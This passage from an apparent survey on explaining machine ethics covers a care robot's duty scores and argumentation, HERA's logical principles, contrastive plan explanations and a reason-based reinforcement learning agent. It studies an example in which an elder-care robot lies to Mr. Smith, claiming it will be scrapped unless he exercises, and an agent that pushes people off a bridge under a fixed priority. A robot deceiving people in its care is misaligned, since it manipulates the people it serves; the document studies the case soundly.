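| u1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| u2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
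| u3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| u7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

To compare warning with charging, subtract the scores for "charge" from the scores for "warn" and check each difference against a clause. Warning meets every minimum in u7:

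| Duty | Warn | Charge | Difference | Minimum in u7 | What would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Being 2 or more worse |
| Readiness | 0 | 1 | −1 | −4 | Nothing |
| Harm | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | Being less than 1 better |
| Good | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | Being 3 or more worse |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | Nothing |
| Autonomy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | Nothing |
| Immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Being any worse |

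Repeating this for every pair gives the results below. Each cell lists every clause that ranks the action on the left above the action at the top. No clause ranks any pair in the opposite order.

| | Notify | Seek task | Charge | Engage | Remind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warn** | u3, u5 | u7 | u7, u10 | u7, u10 | u7, u8, u10 |
| **Notify** | | u7 | u7, u10 | u7, u10 | u7, u8, u10 |
| **Seek task** | | | u4 | u4, u5 | u4, u5, u8 |
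| **Charge** | | | | u5 | u5, u8 |
| **Engage** | | | | | u5, u8 |

This confirms the order that Liao and colleagues report (warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind), but not all of their reasons. They cite both u5 and u8 for ranking charging above engaging. However, u8 requires an advantage of at least 1 on commitments, and both actions score 0, so only u5 holds. The error doesn't affect the ranking, but an explanation that cited u8 would give a false reason for it.

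Some rankings are supported by more than one clause. Warning ranks above charging under both u7 and u10, and either clause is sufficient. If the robot's owner deleted u7, warning would still rank above charging, but it would no longer rank above returning to the waiting position, because only u7 supports that ranking.

Citing a single clause can also explain very little. Liao and colleagues cite u5 for ranking warning above notifying, but u5 also holds in both directions between two actions with identical scores. Warning ranks higher because the reverse comparison, notifying over warning, satisfies no clause, and it fails u5 because notifying has a lower autonomy score. A good explanation would mention autonomy, as u3 does explicitly by requiring an autonomy advantage of at least 1.

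### Turning the ranking into arguments

Liao and colleagues explain the ranking using formal argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasoning as a network of arguments, some of which attack others. They use a version called assumption-based argumentation, in which one argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's assumptions.

The argument for each action assumes that the action's scores are acceptable. If the scores for warning are acceptable, the robot should warn. If they are acceptable and u7 ranks warning above charging, the scores for charging are not acceptable. This second argument attacks the argument for charging because it contradicts that argument's assumption.

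Engaging and reminding satisfy no duty, so Liao and colleagues leave them out. Four arguments for actions remain, along with six attacking arguments. Warning, notifying and seeking a task each supply an attack on charging. Warning and notifying each supply one on seeking a task, and warning supplies one on notifying. (The formal definition would produce nine attacking arguments, since some pairs meet two clauses, but Liao and colleagues list one per pair.)

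Nothing attacks the assumption that the scores for warning are acceptable, so the argument for warning stands, as do the three attacks that depend on it. These attacks defeat the arguments for the other three actions, leaving warning as the only action. They also defeat every attack that assumes a defeated action's scores are acceptable, such as notifying's attack on charging.

The robot can now explain both why it chose one action and why it did not choose another. If the daughter asks why it warned her mother, it can reply that nothing defeats the argument for warning. In terms of duties, preventing harm to degree 1 overrides degree-1 violations of the duties to do good and respect autonomy. If she asks why it did not go and charge, it can cite the attack from warning and u7. Preventing some harm, even if this violates autonomy to some degree, is preferable to improving readiness by 1.

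Liao and colleagues think people will find this easier to follow than a logical proof, which they expect some people still won't understand. They did not test this on users. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* reports an objection from Sergot, who modelled a different moral dilemma and concluded that argumentation frameworks represent it poorly and do not scale. Six actions give at most 15 pairs to compare, and 50 give at most 1,225.

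### What the proof guarantees

Liao and colleagues prove that their translation is sound and complete. An action can come first in the robot's ranking if and only if at least one acceptable set of arguments supports it, and if only one action can come first, every acceptable set supports that action. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a match between the outputs of two separate models, because the arguments contain the same scores and clauses as the ranking. But the proof covers only which action comes first, not the sentence in which the robot reports its reasons.

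The proof also relies on conditions that the ten clauses don't guarantee. Liao and colleagues leave out actions that satisfy no duty, which they consider less preferable from the start. Suppose one action scores 0 on every duty, and the only alternative scores 1 on readiness and −1 on harm. The first action is preferable by u7, but it has no argument in its favour, so the arguments would support the harmful action.

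The other condition is that the top action in the list ranks at least equal to every other action. Three actions might do the patient equal good and differ only in readiness, with scores of 1, 0 and −1. Because u5 allows an action to be 1 worse on readiness, the worst action ranks at least equal to the middle one, and the middle one at least equal to the best. A sorting routine that compared only neighbours could therefore leave the worst action at the top, although no acceptable set of arguments would support it. Neither problem affects the refused-medicine example, in which all fifteen comparisons fit a single order and the two omitted actions come last.

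### Checking the explanation against the computation

The robot's explanation for charging uses the correct scores and a clause that applies, but it also mentions readiness, which could not have stopped that clause from applying. Scores run from −2 to 2, so no difference between two scores can be lower than −4, the minimum that u7 sets for readiness. The explanation misleadingly suggests that the robot balanced a little harm against a little readiness and a little autonomy, and might have decided differently if the amounts had changed.

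A higher readiness score could not have helped charging in any other way either. Charging is 2 points worse than warning on harm, and only u1 and u2 allow any disadvantage there. Both require an advantage in preventing immobility, which charging does not have.

A second example from Liao and colleagues happens to test this. The robot's sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged, and also abnormal. A separate set of arguments resolves the conflict. "Fully charged" would defeat "low battery" only if the battery were normal, so the robot concludes that the battery is low. Charging now scores 2 on readiness instead of 1, but the robot still warns the patient.

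Liao and colleagues state that the rules for comparing actions stay the same in this second situation, but one comparison changes. Charging is now 3 better than seeking a task on readiness and 2 worse on good, which exactly meets u9. Seeking a task still beats charging by u4, so neither action now ranks above the other, and the robot would be wrong to say that it considered charging worse.

No possible readiness score could have changed the decision to warn, so mentioning readiness can't be defended by calling it an outweighed reason. A promise to meet a friend is outweighed when a child is in a burning building, but a sufficiently important promise might have changed that verdict. An accurate answer would be that warning does more to prevent harm and no less to prevent immobility, and that the battery made no difference.

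The treatment of autonomy is more worrying, because u7 sets its minimum at −4 too. The daughter might conclude from the robot's answer that it overrode her mother's wishes because the intrusion was slight, when it would have done so however great the intrusion was. Autonomy affects the robot's choice between warning and notifying, but it cannot make the robot prefer charging to either.

To be accurate, the robot's answer about why it warned would also have to name the alternative action. The principle looks only at differences between two actions' scores and never balances an action's good scores against its own bad ones. Preventing harm overrides doing good when the alternative is returning to the waiting position, which scores 2 higher on good than warning does. When the alternative is charging, there is no difference in good to override, since both actions score −1.

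*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a plainer form of explanation for GenEth that compares two options on each feature and then refers to the principle. This would avoid some of these problems. A listener who knew the scale and saw a readiness difference of −1 beside a minimum of −4 could work out that readiness had no influence.

### Where the scores and clauses come from

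If the daughter asked why warning scores 1 on harm, the robot could only point to its decision tree. A program derived the tree from example situations that the project's ethicist had scored, and the robot's arguments use the tree's scores without justifying them. But many disagreements will be about the scores. Someone who thinks a late dose is harmless may accept all ten clauses and still think the robot should have left the patient alone.

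An earlier robot by Anderson and Anderson, a small humanoid called Nao, had duty scores that were easier to trace. An overseer entered the time for the medicine, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how many hours that harm would take to develop, along with similar figures for the benefits. The robot used these figures to adjust its scores as time passed. If the robot overestimated the harm, a doctor could find the estimate responsible and correct it.

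*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) brings part of this step into the argumentation by using each agent's values to determine which reasons are morally relevant before the arguments compete. The paper illustrates the approach with a worked example in a home. An explanation could then include why a reason counted as relevant, though someone would still have to supply the values.

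The origin of the clauses is also unclear. Anderson and Anderson propose justifying an action by tracing the relevant clause back to the cases behind it, and GenEth's screen does link each case to a clause it satisfies. But Liao and colleagues concede that they have not represented the relation between the principle and its cases. In the published driving example, Anderson and Anderson mistakenly match the first case to clause 4 and the fifth to clause 5. By the clauses as they list them, the first case satisfies clause 5 and the fifth satisfies clause 4.

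Links of this kind also miss some of the cases that shaped a clause. In the fourth driving case, there is a bale of hay ahead and a vehicle close behind, and the car should take over. This case satisfies a new clause about collisions. But its reverse had satisfied an older clause about lanes and autonomy, so GenEth also added a minimum for harm to that clause. A graph that links the case only to a clause it satisfies would not show that the case changed the older clause.

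For the care robot, the history behind a minimum matters most where u7 sets it at −4. The ethicists may have judged that preventing harm outranks any loss of readiness or autonomy. Or GenEth may have left those minimums at their starting values because nobody entered a case in which readiness or autonomy should have taken priority. The robot would give the daughter the same explanation either way, but the explanation would reflect the ethicists' judgment only in the first case.

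## Agents that judge actions by logical principles

The care robot's principle only compares actions, so if all six options were terrible, the robot would still pick one and could not classify it as forbidden. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software library that can classify an action as permissible or forbidden. Its users describe a situation as a causal model and an ethical principle as a logical formula. The program classifies an action as permissible if the resulting situation satisfies the formula.

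*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) gave the library several principles, partly so that a robot could hesitate and ask a person when the principles conflicted. The prototype robot, IMMANUEL, explained its verdicts with stored sentence patterns. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) showed how to derive the reasons from the formulas. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) also starts from explicit principles, but its explanations come from formal argumentation, as do those of Liao and colleagues for the care robot.

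### The model and the principle

Lindner and Möllney use a symmetric version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill person 1. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill person 2. The model has five main parts:

| Part of the model | Trolley case |
|---|---|
| Actions | Pull the lever; refrain |
| Consequences | Person 1 dies; person 2 dies |
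| Causal equations | Person 1 dies if the bystander does not pull; person 2 dies if the bystander pulls |
| Intentions | When pulling: to pull and to save person 1. When refraining: only to refrain |
| Values | Each death −1; each survival +1; both actions 0 |

Anything with a negative value is bad. (Lindner and Möllney's printed definition has the inequality reversed, but their example and the 2017 paper both treat negative values as bad.)

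An action causes a consequence, in HERA's sense, if both occur and the consequence would not have occurred with the action switched off. The do-no-harm principle permits an action if it causes nothing bad:

for every consequence c: Bad(c) → ¬Causes(action, c)

The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". If the bystander pulls the lever, person 2 dies, and would have lived otherwise, so pulling is forbidden. If the bystander refrains, person 1 dies. To test whether refraining caused this, HERA switches off "refrain" but leaves "pull" off as well. Person 1 still dies, so refraining didn't cause the death and is permissible. HERA can leave both off, even though a bystander who doesn't refrain must pull, because Lindner and Möllney deliberately keep "refrain" out of the causal equations to distinguish causing harm from letting it happen.

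### Extracting the reasons

HERA could explain its verdict by reciting the whole formula, but even this small case produces four conditions, one for each possible death and survival. Two of them hold automatically when the bystander refrains, because nothing can cause person 1's survival or person 2's death if neither happens. The other two settle the verdict. In symbols, with ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and":

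(¬Causes(refrain, death of 1) ∨ ¬Bad(death of 1)) ∧ (¬Causes(refrain, survival of 2) ∨ ¬Bad(survival of 2))

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict whatever else is true. Logicians call it a prime implicant. To make this formula true, it is enough to make one statement true in each bracket, which gives four possibilities. (Lindner and Möllney's paper misprints the last two.)

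| Possible sufficient reason | True in this case? |
|---|---|
| Refraining causes neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival | Yes |
| Refraining does not cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival is not bad | Yes |
| Person 1's death is not bad, and refraining does not cause person 2's survival | No |
| Neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival is bad | No |

HERA cites only reasons that are true in its model, so it can give either of the first two explanations. Both are correct, but both include a remark about person 2's survival that would baffle most listeners.

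A necessary reason is a minimal condition without which the verdict would have been different. In logic this is a prime implicate, and each bracket here is one. The bracket about person 1 would be false only if refraining caused person 1's death and the death was bad. Since the death is bad in the model, Lindner and Möllney drop that part, leaving "refraining does not cause person 1's death". This condition is necessary only as long as the death counts as bad. The bracket about person 2 stays whole because two facts would have to change to make it false, so that refraining caused person 2's survival and that survival was bad.

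Lindner and Möllney get their most natural explanations from necessary reasons that are also part of a sufficient reason. They adapt this from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who analysed a cause as a necessary part of a condition that is sufficient, but not necessary, for the effect. "Refraining does not cause person 1's death" qualifies because it is necessary and appears in both of the true sufficient reasons. The either-or condition about person 2 does not qualify, because no sufficient reason contains both halves. HERA can therefore generate the explanation that refraining is permissible because it does not cause person 1's death.

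To explain why pulling is forbidden, HERA applies the same method to the negation of the formula. It finds one true sufficient reason, which is that person 2's death is bad and pulling causes it. Each part is also necessary, so HERA can cite either the badness of the death or the fact that pulling causes it. A listener who doesn't know the principle may still ask why causing a death should make pulling forbidden. Lindner and Möllney leave open how HERA should answer.

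### When each of two reasons is enough

Suppose instead that both people are safe unless the bystander pulls the lever, which would kill them both. Pulling is forbidden, and HERA finds two sufficient reasons: pulling causes person 1's death, which is bad, and pulling causes person 2's death, which is bad. Philosophers call such a verdict overdetermined because either reason alone would be enough.

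To reverse the verdict, something would have to change about both deaths. Either pulling would have to stop causing each one, or the death would have to stop being bad. This gives four necessary reasons, and all four mention both deaths:

- Pulling causes person 1's death or person 2's death.
- Person 1's death is bad or person 2's death is bad.
- Pulling causes person 1's death, or person 2's death is bad.
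- Person 1's death is bad, or pulling causes person 2's death.

Each sufficient reason mentions only one death, so no necessary reason can be part of a sufficient one. HERA's most natural type of explanation doesn't exist in this case, and Lindner and Möllney recommend using the other two types instead.

As with the stolen book, changing one feature at a time would mislead a tester here, because saving only one of the two people leaves the verdict the same, whichever one it is. (Shapley values, an attribution method that researchers apply after a decision, would divide the credit equally between the deaths.)

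Most people would say that pulling kills two people. This is a reasonable answer if the listener understands that killing either person would have been enough to rule out pulling. Otherwise it may suggest that the number mattered, which is misleading because the do-no-harm formula treats one death and two the same way.

### Why the search is slow

HERA uses a program called a SAT solver to find every combination of truth values that satisfies the formula. It discards impossible combinations, such as those in which the same event is both good and bad, then looks for the smallest parts of the remaining ones that guarantee the verdict. Lindner and Möllney report that this process is very fast for refraining under the do-no-harm principle but takes several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer under the principle of double effect. That principle permits an action with a bad side effect if the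 action itself is not bad, the agent intends something good and nothing bad, the bad effect is not a means to the good one, and the good outweighs the bad.

They attribute the delay to two facts. Finding even one prime implicant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and HERA looks for all of them. The do-no-harm formula shows how quickly the list can grow. A permissible action with n consequences produces n brackets with two choices in each, which gives 2ⁿ possible sufficient reasons but only n necessary ones. Two consequences, as in the trolley case, give 4 possible sufficient reasons, and ten give 1,024.

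Lindner and Möllney suggest using faster algorithms for principles with a simple logical form. A robot could also avoid listing every reason, since it needs only one that is true in the case at hand. It could start with all the relevant facts and drop them one by one as long as the rest still guaranteed the verdict. That would yield one sufficient reason, though it might not be the most helpful one.

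### Explaining whole plans

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to plans, the sequences of actions that robots usually carry out. Under the paper's deontological principle, a plan is permissible if none of its actions is bad in itself. A short forerunner, *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), gives the simplest case, in which a plan is forbidden because it includes a lie. The badness of lying is then both a sufficient and a necessary reason for forbidding the plan.

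If a plan contains two bad actions, each is a sufficient reason to forbid it. Krarup and colleagues look for the smallest set that includes something from every sufficient reason. Here that set contains both actions, so their system names them together and the user learns that both must be removed. The same method would recover the four necessary reasons above in the case of the lever that kills two people, so it is a sensible way to explain overdetermined verdicts.

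Their main addition is the contrastive explanation, which answers questions like "Why A rather than B?" They take an example from the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a retired thief plans a burglary with his care robot to impress a woman called Jennifer. Frank might ask why they are carrying out a burglary rather than buying Jennifer flowers. To answer, the system has to work out what buying the flowers would involve.

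The user asks about including, excluding or reordering actions, and chooses an ethical principle. The system adds both as constraints to the robot's planning problem and searches for a new plan. To enforce deontology, it removes every bad action from the robot's repertoire. To enforce do-no-harm, it tracks which bad facts the plan has produced and rejects any plan that ends with one of them still true. To enforce utilitarianism, it works down from the most valuable final state until it finds one the robot can reach, and rejects the user's goal if that state doesn't satisfy it. If no plan fits both the user's suggestion and the principle, the system drops the principle and plans again so that it can explain what is wrong with the suggestion. It then extracts the necessary reasons for its verdict on each plan and presents the differences.

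Krarup and colleagues illustrate this with a railway conductor whose planning system has let a train head for five people instead of diverting it towards one. The conductor asks why the system refrained from pulling the lever, and selects the do-no-harm principle. No plan that includes pulling the lever satisfies that principle, so the system sets the principle aside to build such a plan, then compares it with the original. Under do-no-harm, pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the one death, while refraining is permissible because it does not cause the five.

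The conductor then asks the same question under utilitarianism. The system answers that refraining is permissible under do-no-harm, and that pulling is permissible under utilitarianism because saving five lives is better than saving one. Both statements are true, but the comparison is lopsided because it judges each plan by a different principle and omits that utilitarianism forbids refraining. The answer may help the conductor choose a plan, but it can't explain why the system originally refrained, since utilitarianism played no part in that decision.

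Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people understand a robot's principle. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, after excluding anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Each participant read a robot's judgment of the standard trolley problem, with five people on one track and one on the other. The robot explained its judgment using deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm, with or without a comparison to the alternative, which made six groups of 37 to 44 people.

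Participants then predicted what the robot would say about a new case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a very large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. They rated how likely the robot was to call pushing, refraining, both or neither ethical. Those who had read a deontological or do-no-harm explanation thought the robot less likely to approve of pushing, and more likely to approve of refraining, than those who had read a utilitarian one. These differences were statistically significant with and without the comparison.

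The contrast between deontology and utilitarianism is the best evidence that participants used the robots' reasons. Both robots had said that pulling the lever was permissible, so participants could not have predicted different answers from the verdict alone. The do-no-harm robot had said that pulling was impermissible, and participants who read its explanation might have assumed that it would reject pushing too. A group that saw only the verdict would have helped to separate the effect of the reason from that of the verdict, but there was no such group. Participants who read the deontological explanation learned that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, but they had to use their own moral judgment to guess that the robot would judge pushing a man to his death differently.

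Mentioning the alternative made less difference. Contrastive explanations generally had stronger effects than plain ones, but no difference between the two was statistically significant. The comparison seems to have helped most with do-no-harm, where people who saw it were more inclined to expect the robot to permit refraining (p = 0.065). This makes sense, because the plain version said only that pulling was impermissible, so readers could not be sure how the robot judged doing nothing. With deontology, the comparison made people more inclined to expect the robot to reject both options (p = 0.07). Krarup and colleagues present this as another sign of contrast's influence, but the effect was in the wrong direction, since the robot had told these people that doing nothing is not inherently bad.

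### The wrong kind of reason

Lindner and Möllney doubt that reasons taken from a principle suit every situation. If you visit a friend in hospital, it would be odd to explain that visiting is not bad or that it causes no harm. A fitting explanation would be that you care about your friend. They take the example from a 1976 paper by the philosopher Michael Stocker, later translated into French (Stocker, 2008). In Stocker's version, the patient discovers that the visitor came out of duty rather than friendship.

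Stocker argues that in a good life, people's motives match the reasons they think justify their actions. He claims that modern ethical theories make this impossible, because love and friendship require us to value a particular person for their own sake. If your only motive for seeing a friend is to produce as much good as possible, you could replace the friend with anyone else who would let you produce the same amount.

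Some of the oddness in Lindner and Möllney's examples has a simpler cause, which is that showing an action is permitted doesn't explain why someone chose it. If you visit a friend, "It causes no harm" explains why you may go, but not why you went. Similarly, GRACE's moral rules don't explain why it chose one permitted action over another. Stocker's objection goes further, because your friend would be hurt even by an answer that does explain why you went, such as "I came because this would do the most good."

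Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, replies that agents can act rightly without thinking about the standard that makes their actions right. In his example, Juan does things for his wife because "I love Linda. I even like her." When a friend asks about all the needier people he could help, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have close relationships. He doesn't act on this thought day to day, but he would live differently if he considered his life morally indefensible. *The Alienation Objection*, an online overview of the debate, notes that this remains unsatisfying because Juan's love is justified by its usefulness, whereas concern for a particular person seems to be the right reason in itself.

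*The Right Wrong-Makers* (Chappell, 2020) offers a reply that suits machine explanations better. It distinguishes a theory's criterion, which states what all right actions have in common, from the particular features that make an action right. If someone kicks Joe in the shins for no reason, the features that make this wrong concern what the kick does to Joe. Citing a property that all wrong actions share, perhaps a failure to maximise value, only summarises the theory. Similarly, a utilitarian's reason to visit a friend can be that it will cheer him up, because overall welfare matters only insofar as each person does.

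HERA already does something like this when it forbids an action. The reason "Pulling causes the death of person 2" states who is harmed and how, and leaves the principle implicit. Its reasons for permitting an action are less satisfying, because the do-no-harm principle requires only the absence of harm. The principle of double effect would give better reasons, since it requires the agent to intend something good. If the model listed the friend's happiness as the only good consequence that the visitor intended, HERA could extract it as a reason.

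That reason would be faithful to the model, but it would not show that the robot cared about anyone, because an intention in HERA is an entry that somebody typed into a list. Woodcock (2010), in *Moral Schizophrenia and the Paradox of Friendship*, argues that Stocker's split between motives and reasons doesn't refute modern ethical theories but may still identify a real psychological problem. For a program whose only motives are entries in a list, honesty is the more pressing problem. If a hospital robot said "I came because I care about you", its explanation would be more plausible than HERA's but less faithful.

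### What the person who writes the model decides

HERA computes its verdict and its reasons from the same formula and model, so the reasons are faithful almost by construction. They can still be wrong about the world, because a person has to decide what causes what, what the agent intends and how good or bad everything is.

Lindner and colleagues describe an elder-care robot that tries to get a man named Mr. Smith to exercise. It tells him, falsely, that its owners will send it to the junkyard if he doesn't exercise. He believes this, exercises and becomes healthier. To record that lying is bad, someone modeling this case can give a value of −1 either to the lie itself or to the false belief it produces. Lindner and colleagues work out the verdicts under the principle of double effect, and the verdicts under the other principles follow from their definitions.

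| Where the −1 goes | Deontology | Do-no-harm | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lie | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden: the action is bad in itself |
| The false belief | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden: a bad effect is the means to a good one |

Changing a single number reverses the verdict under deontology and do-no-harm, and changes only the explanation under double effect. In every case, HERA would correctly report how it reached its conclusion, but its reports would not help Mr. Smith's family decide which model was right.

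The trolley verdicts depend on similar choices. According to many textbooks, deontology forbids pulling the lever, but HERA permits it because Lindner and Möllney gave the action a value of zero. They acknowledge that a modeller who regards pulling the lever as a killing could give it a negative value and get the textbook answer. HERA's explanation that pulling "is not bad" therefore only restates the value they assigned. The verdict on refraining depends on how the modeller writes the equation for person 1's death. If person 1 died when the bystander refrains, instead of when the bystander does not pull, refraining would count as causing the death, and do-no-harm would forbid both options.

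Even the definition of "causes" can produce a faithful explanation that most people would reject. In another case from Lindner and colleagues, an overloaded boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throws the biggest passenger into the sea. That passenger dies either way, so by HERA's definition throwing him overboard does not cause his death. The principle of double effect permits the action, and the do-no-harm principle would too. Krarup and colleagues say that a plan causes a fact if one of its actions has that fact as an effect and it is still true at the end. If the model listed the passenger's death as an effect of throwing him overboard, their do-no-harm principle would forbid it. Two robots using the same principle could therefore give different answers about whether the crew caused the death, and someone who heard only the word "cause" would not know why.

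Lindner and colleagues consider it a limitation of HERA that people must build these models by hand, and they propose letting a robot learn the values. In their example, adapted from earlier work on machine values, a robot doesn't know whether it should bake three people a cake or kill them. It starts with four models, in which cakes and deaths are each either good or bad, and considers all four equally likely. It assumes that people are more likely to praise good things and condemn bad ones. Under utilitarianism, it initially gives each action a 50% chance of being permissible. Seeing someone praise a cake does not change this, because killing might still be better. After it sees someone condemn a death, the chance rises to 80% for baking and falls to 20% for killing.

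A robot that learned its values this way could explain where they came from, which HERA's ordinary explanations cannot do. If asked why it considered deaths bad, it could cite a time when someone condemned one. But it would have learned only what people praise and condemn, so if they praised the wrong things, it would accurately report a bad reason for its judgment.

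## Agents that learn which features are reasons

HERA relies on models that people build by hand. Some newer agents start with few moral reasons or none and acquire them from people who correct their behaviour. Others receive a list of reasons and estimate the weight of each from judged cases. People can read these agents' reasons because they are stored as rules or numbers. But the agents may still depend on neural networks to detect the relevant facts and to carry out the actions that the reasons require.

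### Default rules and priorities

The philosopher John Horty models a reason as the premise of a default rule, which is a rule that applies unless something overrides it. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, builds a learning agent on this logic. Dargasz's test case is a robot that has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. If it bumps into someone on the bridge, that person may fall into the river. Other people fall in from the shore, and they drown unless the robot pulls them out. Two rules cover the moral side of the problem:

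- B → C: if there is a person on the bridge, do not push anyone off.
- D → R: if there is a person in the water, rescue them.

Usually the robot can obey both duties. But if someone on the bridge is directly in front of it and the quickest way to a drowning person is straight ahead, no single step satisfies both. The robot detects this and adds a third fact to B and D, ¬(C ∧ R), which means that it cannot do both.

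Horty's logic then looks for a set of rules that the agent can consistently accept. Relative to a given set, a rule is binding if it passes three tests:

1. Its premise is true, or follows from the facts and the set's conclusions.
2. The facts and the set's conclusions do not rule out its conclusion.
3. No higher-priority rule with a true premise rules out its conclusion.

A set is acceptable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. Two rules make four possible sets:

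| Rules in the set | No priority | Rescue first | Not pushing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Do not push | Acceptable | Fails | Acceptable |
| Rescue | Acceptable | Acceptable | Fails |
| Both | Fails | Fails | Fails |

For example, when the rescue rule has higher priority, the set containing only "do not push" fails the third test, because the rescue rule's premise is true and the robot can't obey both rules.

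The priority order therefore determines what the robot does and how it can explain it. If rescue ranks first, the robot steps forward and may push the person off the bridge. It can explain that someone was drowning and that the person on the bridge was a lower-ranked reason to stop. If not pushing ranks first, the rescue rule is temporarily set aside, and the robot picks whichever action other than stepping forward best helps it deliver the parcel. It rechecks for conflict at every step, so once the person on the bridge has moved away, both rules apply and it goes to the rescue.

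If there is no priority, two sets are acceptable, and Dargasz's agent picks one at random so that it can still act. If the agent then spared the person on the bridge, the explanation "there was someone in my way" would be misleading unless it also mentioned the random choice.

A priority order ranks reasons but contains no amounts, so under these two rules five people on the bridge count for no more than one person, and lower-ranked reasons can never together outweigh a higher-ranked one.

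### Learning reasons from a judge

Dargasz's agent starts with no moral rules. A judge watches it and, when it does something wrong, tells it which duty it should have followed and which fact was the reason. If the agent carries on with its delivery while someone drowns, the judge gives it the duty to rescue and the fact that a person is in the water. The agent adds this rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above every rule it was acting on at the time. If the agent already has the rule to rescue and a rule against harming people on the bridge, and it spares someone on the bridge while another person drowns, the correction teaches it only that rescue comes first.

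If followed literally, this procedure can record a priority that the judge never meant to teach. For example, an agent that knows only the rule against pushing might ignore a drowning person while someone else is on the bridge, well out of the agent's way. When the judge points out the duty to rescue, the agent ranks it above the rule against pushing because that rule was in force, even though the two duties don't conflict here. A judge who thinks not pushing matters more will object when the agent later pushes someone, and the agent will add the opposite ranking. Each rule then defeats the other, and the only acceptable set is the empty one, so the agent would follow neither duty. Dargasz's judge wanted rescue to come first, so the experiments could not expose this problem. Before the second correction, the agent could accurately report that it ranked rescue first, but it would be wrong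 to say that the judge had taught it this ranking.

The rules produce duties, and neural networks turn the duties into movements. Dargasz distinguishes goals, such as rescuing someone, from constraints, such as not pushing anyone. When a goal is binding, a network trained to rescue people controls the agent. When only constraints are binding, the delivery network still controls the agent, but a filter called a shield blocks dangerous actions. The shield uses another network, which Dargasz trained to find the action most likely to push someone off. If that network gives an action a risk score above 0.8, the shield blocks it.

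### What the bridge experiments found

Dargasz tested the agent in a simulated seven-by-seven grid. One person crossed the bridge, and another walked along the far shore until they fell in at a dangerous spot. A simple program acted as the judge. After 100 episodes of feedback, the agent had learned both rules and which one was meant to take priority.

Dargasz compared it with an agent trained by a method that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had developed. This rival has no explicit reasons. It learns from a single reward that combines delivering, rescuing and not pushing, with enough weight on the moral parts that the highest-scoring behaviour is also the most ethical. Each agent then completed 1,000 test episodes:

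| | Reason-based agent | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent detected 44 conflicts between its duties and pushed someone each time, as its priority order required. The rival agent had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where the walker would fall in, and it went there in advance. The reason-based agent made fewer rescues because it often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

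The rival got better results. Dargasz replies that it had overfitted by learning peculiarities of one simulated world. A real robot would not know where the next person will fall in or how long they can stay afloat, and a judge who doesn't know these things can't teach the robot to rely on them. This reply is convincing about the dangerous spot but less convincing about waiting, since a human rescuer would also consider whether the swimmer could last another second.

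Further tests showed more clearly the harm a strict priority can cause. Dargasz started every run with the conflict already present and introduced chance. A collision had a 50% probability of knocking the person on the bridge into the water, and a person in the water had a 10% probability of drowning at each step. In 1,000 runs, the agent pushed someone in 456 times and completed 761 rescues. When Dargasz raised the drowning probability to 30%, the agent still pushed someone in 450 times but completed only 413 rescues. Its explanation would have been the same in both settings. If waiting one step would have cleared the bridge, the agent in the first setting accepted a 50% risk of pushing a second person into the water to avoid a 10% risk of the first person drowning.

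Dargasz argues that the priority remains reasonable for a judge who doesn't know these probabilities, but regards the agent's failure to consider likely outcomes as a limitation. One remedy is a version of Horty's logic in which priorities are themselves conclusions of rules. A sign that a swimmer was about to go under could then be a reason to put rescue first, and the agent could cite it.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, make a related criticism of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who rank values in a fixed order even though the relative importance of two values can change with the situation. The criticism applies equally to Dargasz's fixed priorities.

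Knoks and Slavkovik also explain the value of separate reasons with the example of smoking, which is good because it gives pleasure and bad because it damages health. A single reward for smoking merges the two, so an agent trained on it can give little explanation beyond having maximised its reward. Dargasz's agent can at least cite the person in the water as a reason, but it could not explain why a person in the water is a reason for rescue. Knoks and Slavkovik think that such an explanation requires a substantive moral theory, for example about consequences or dignity.

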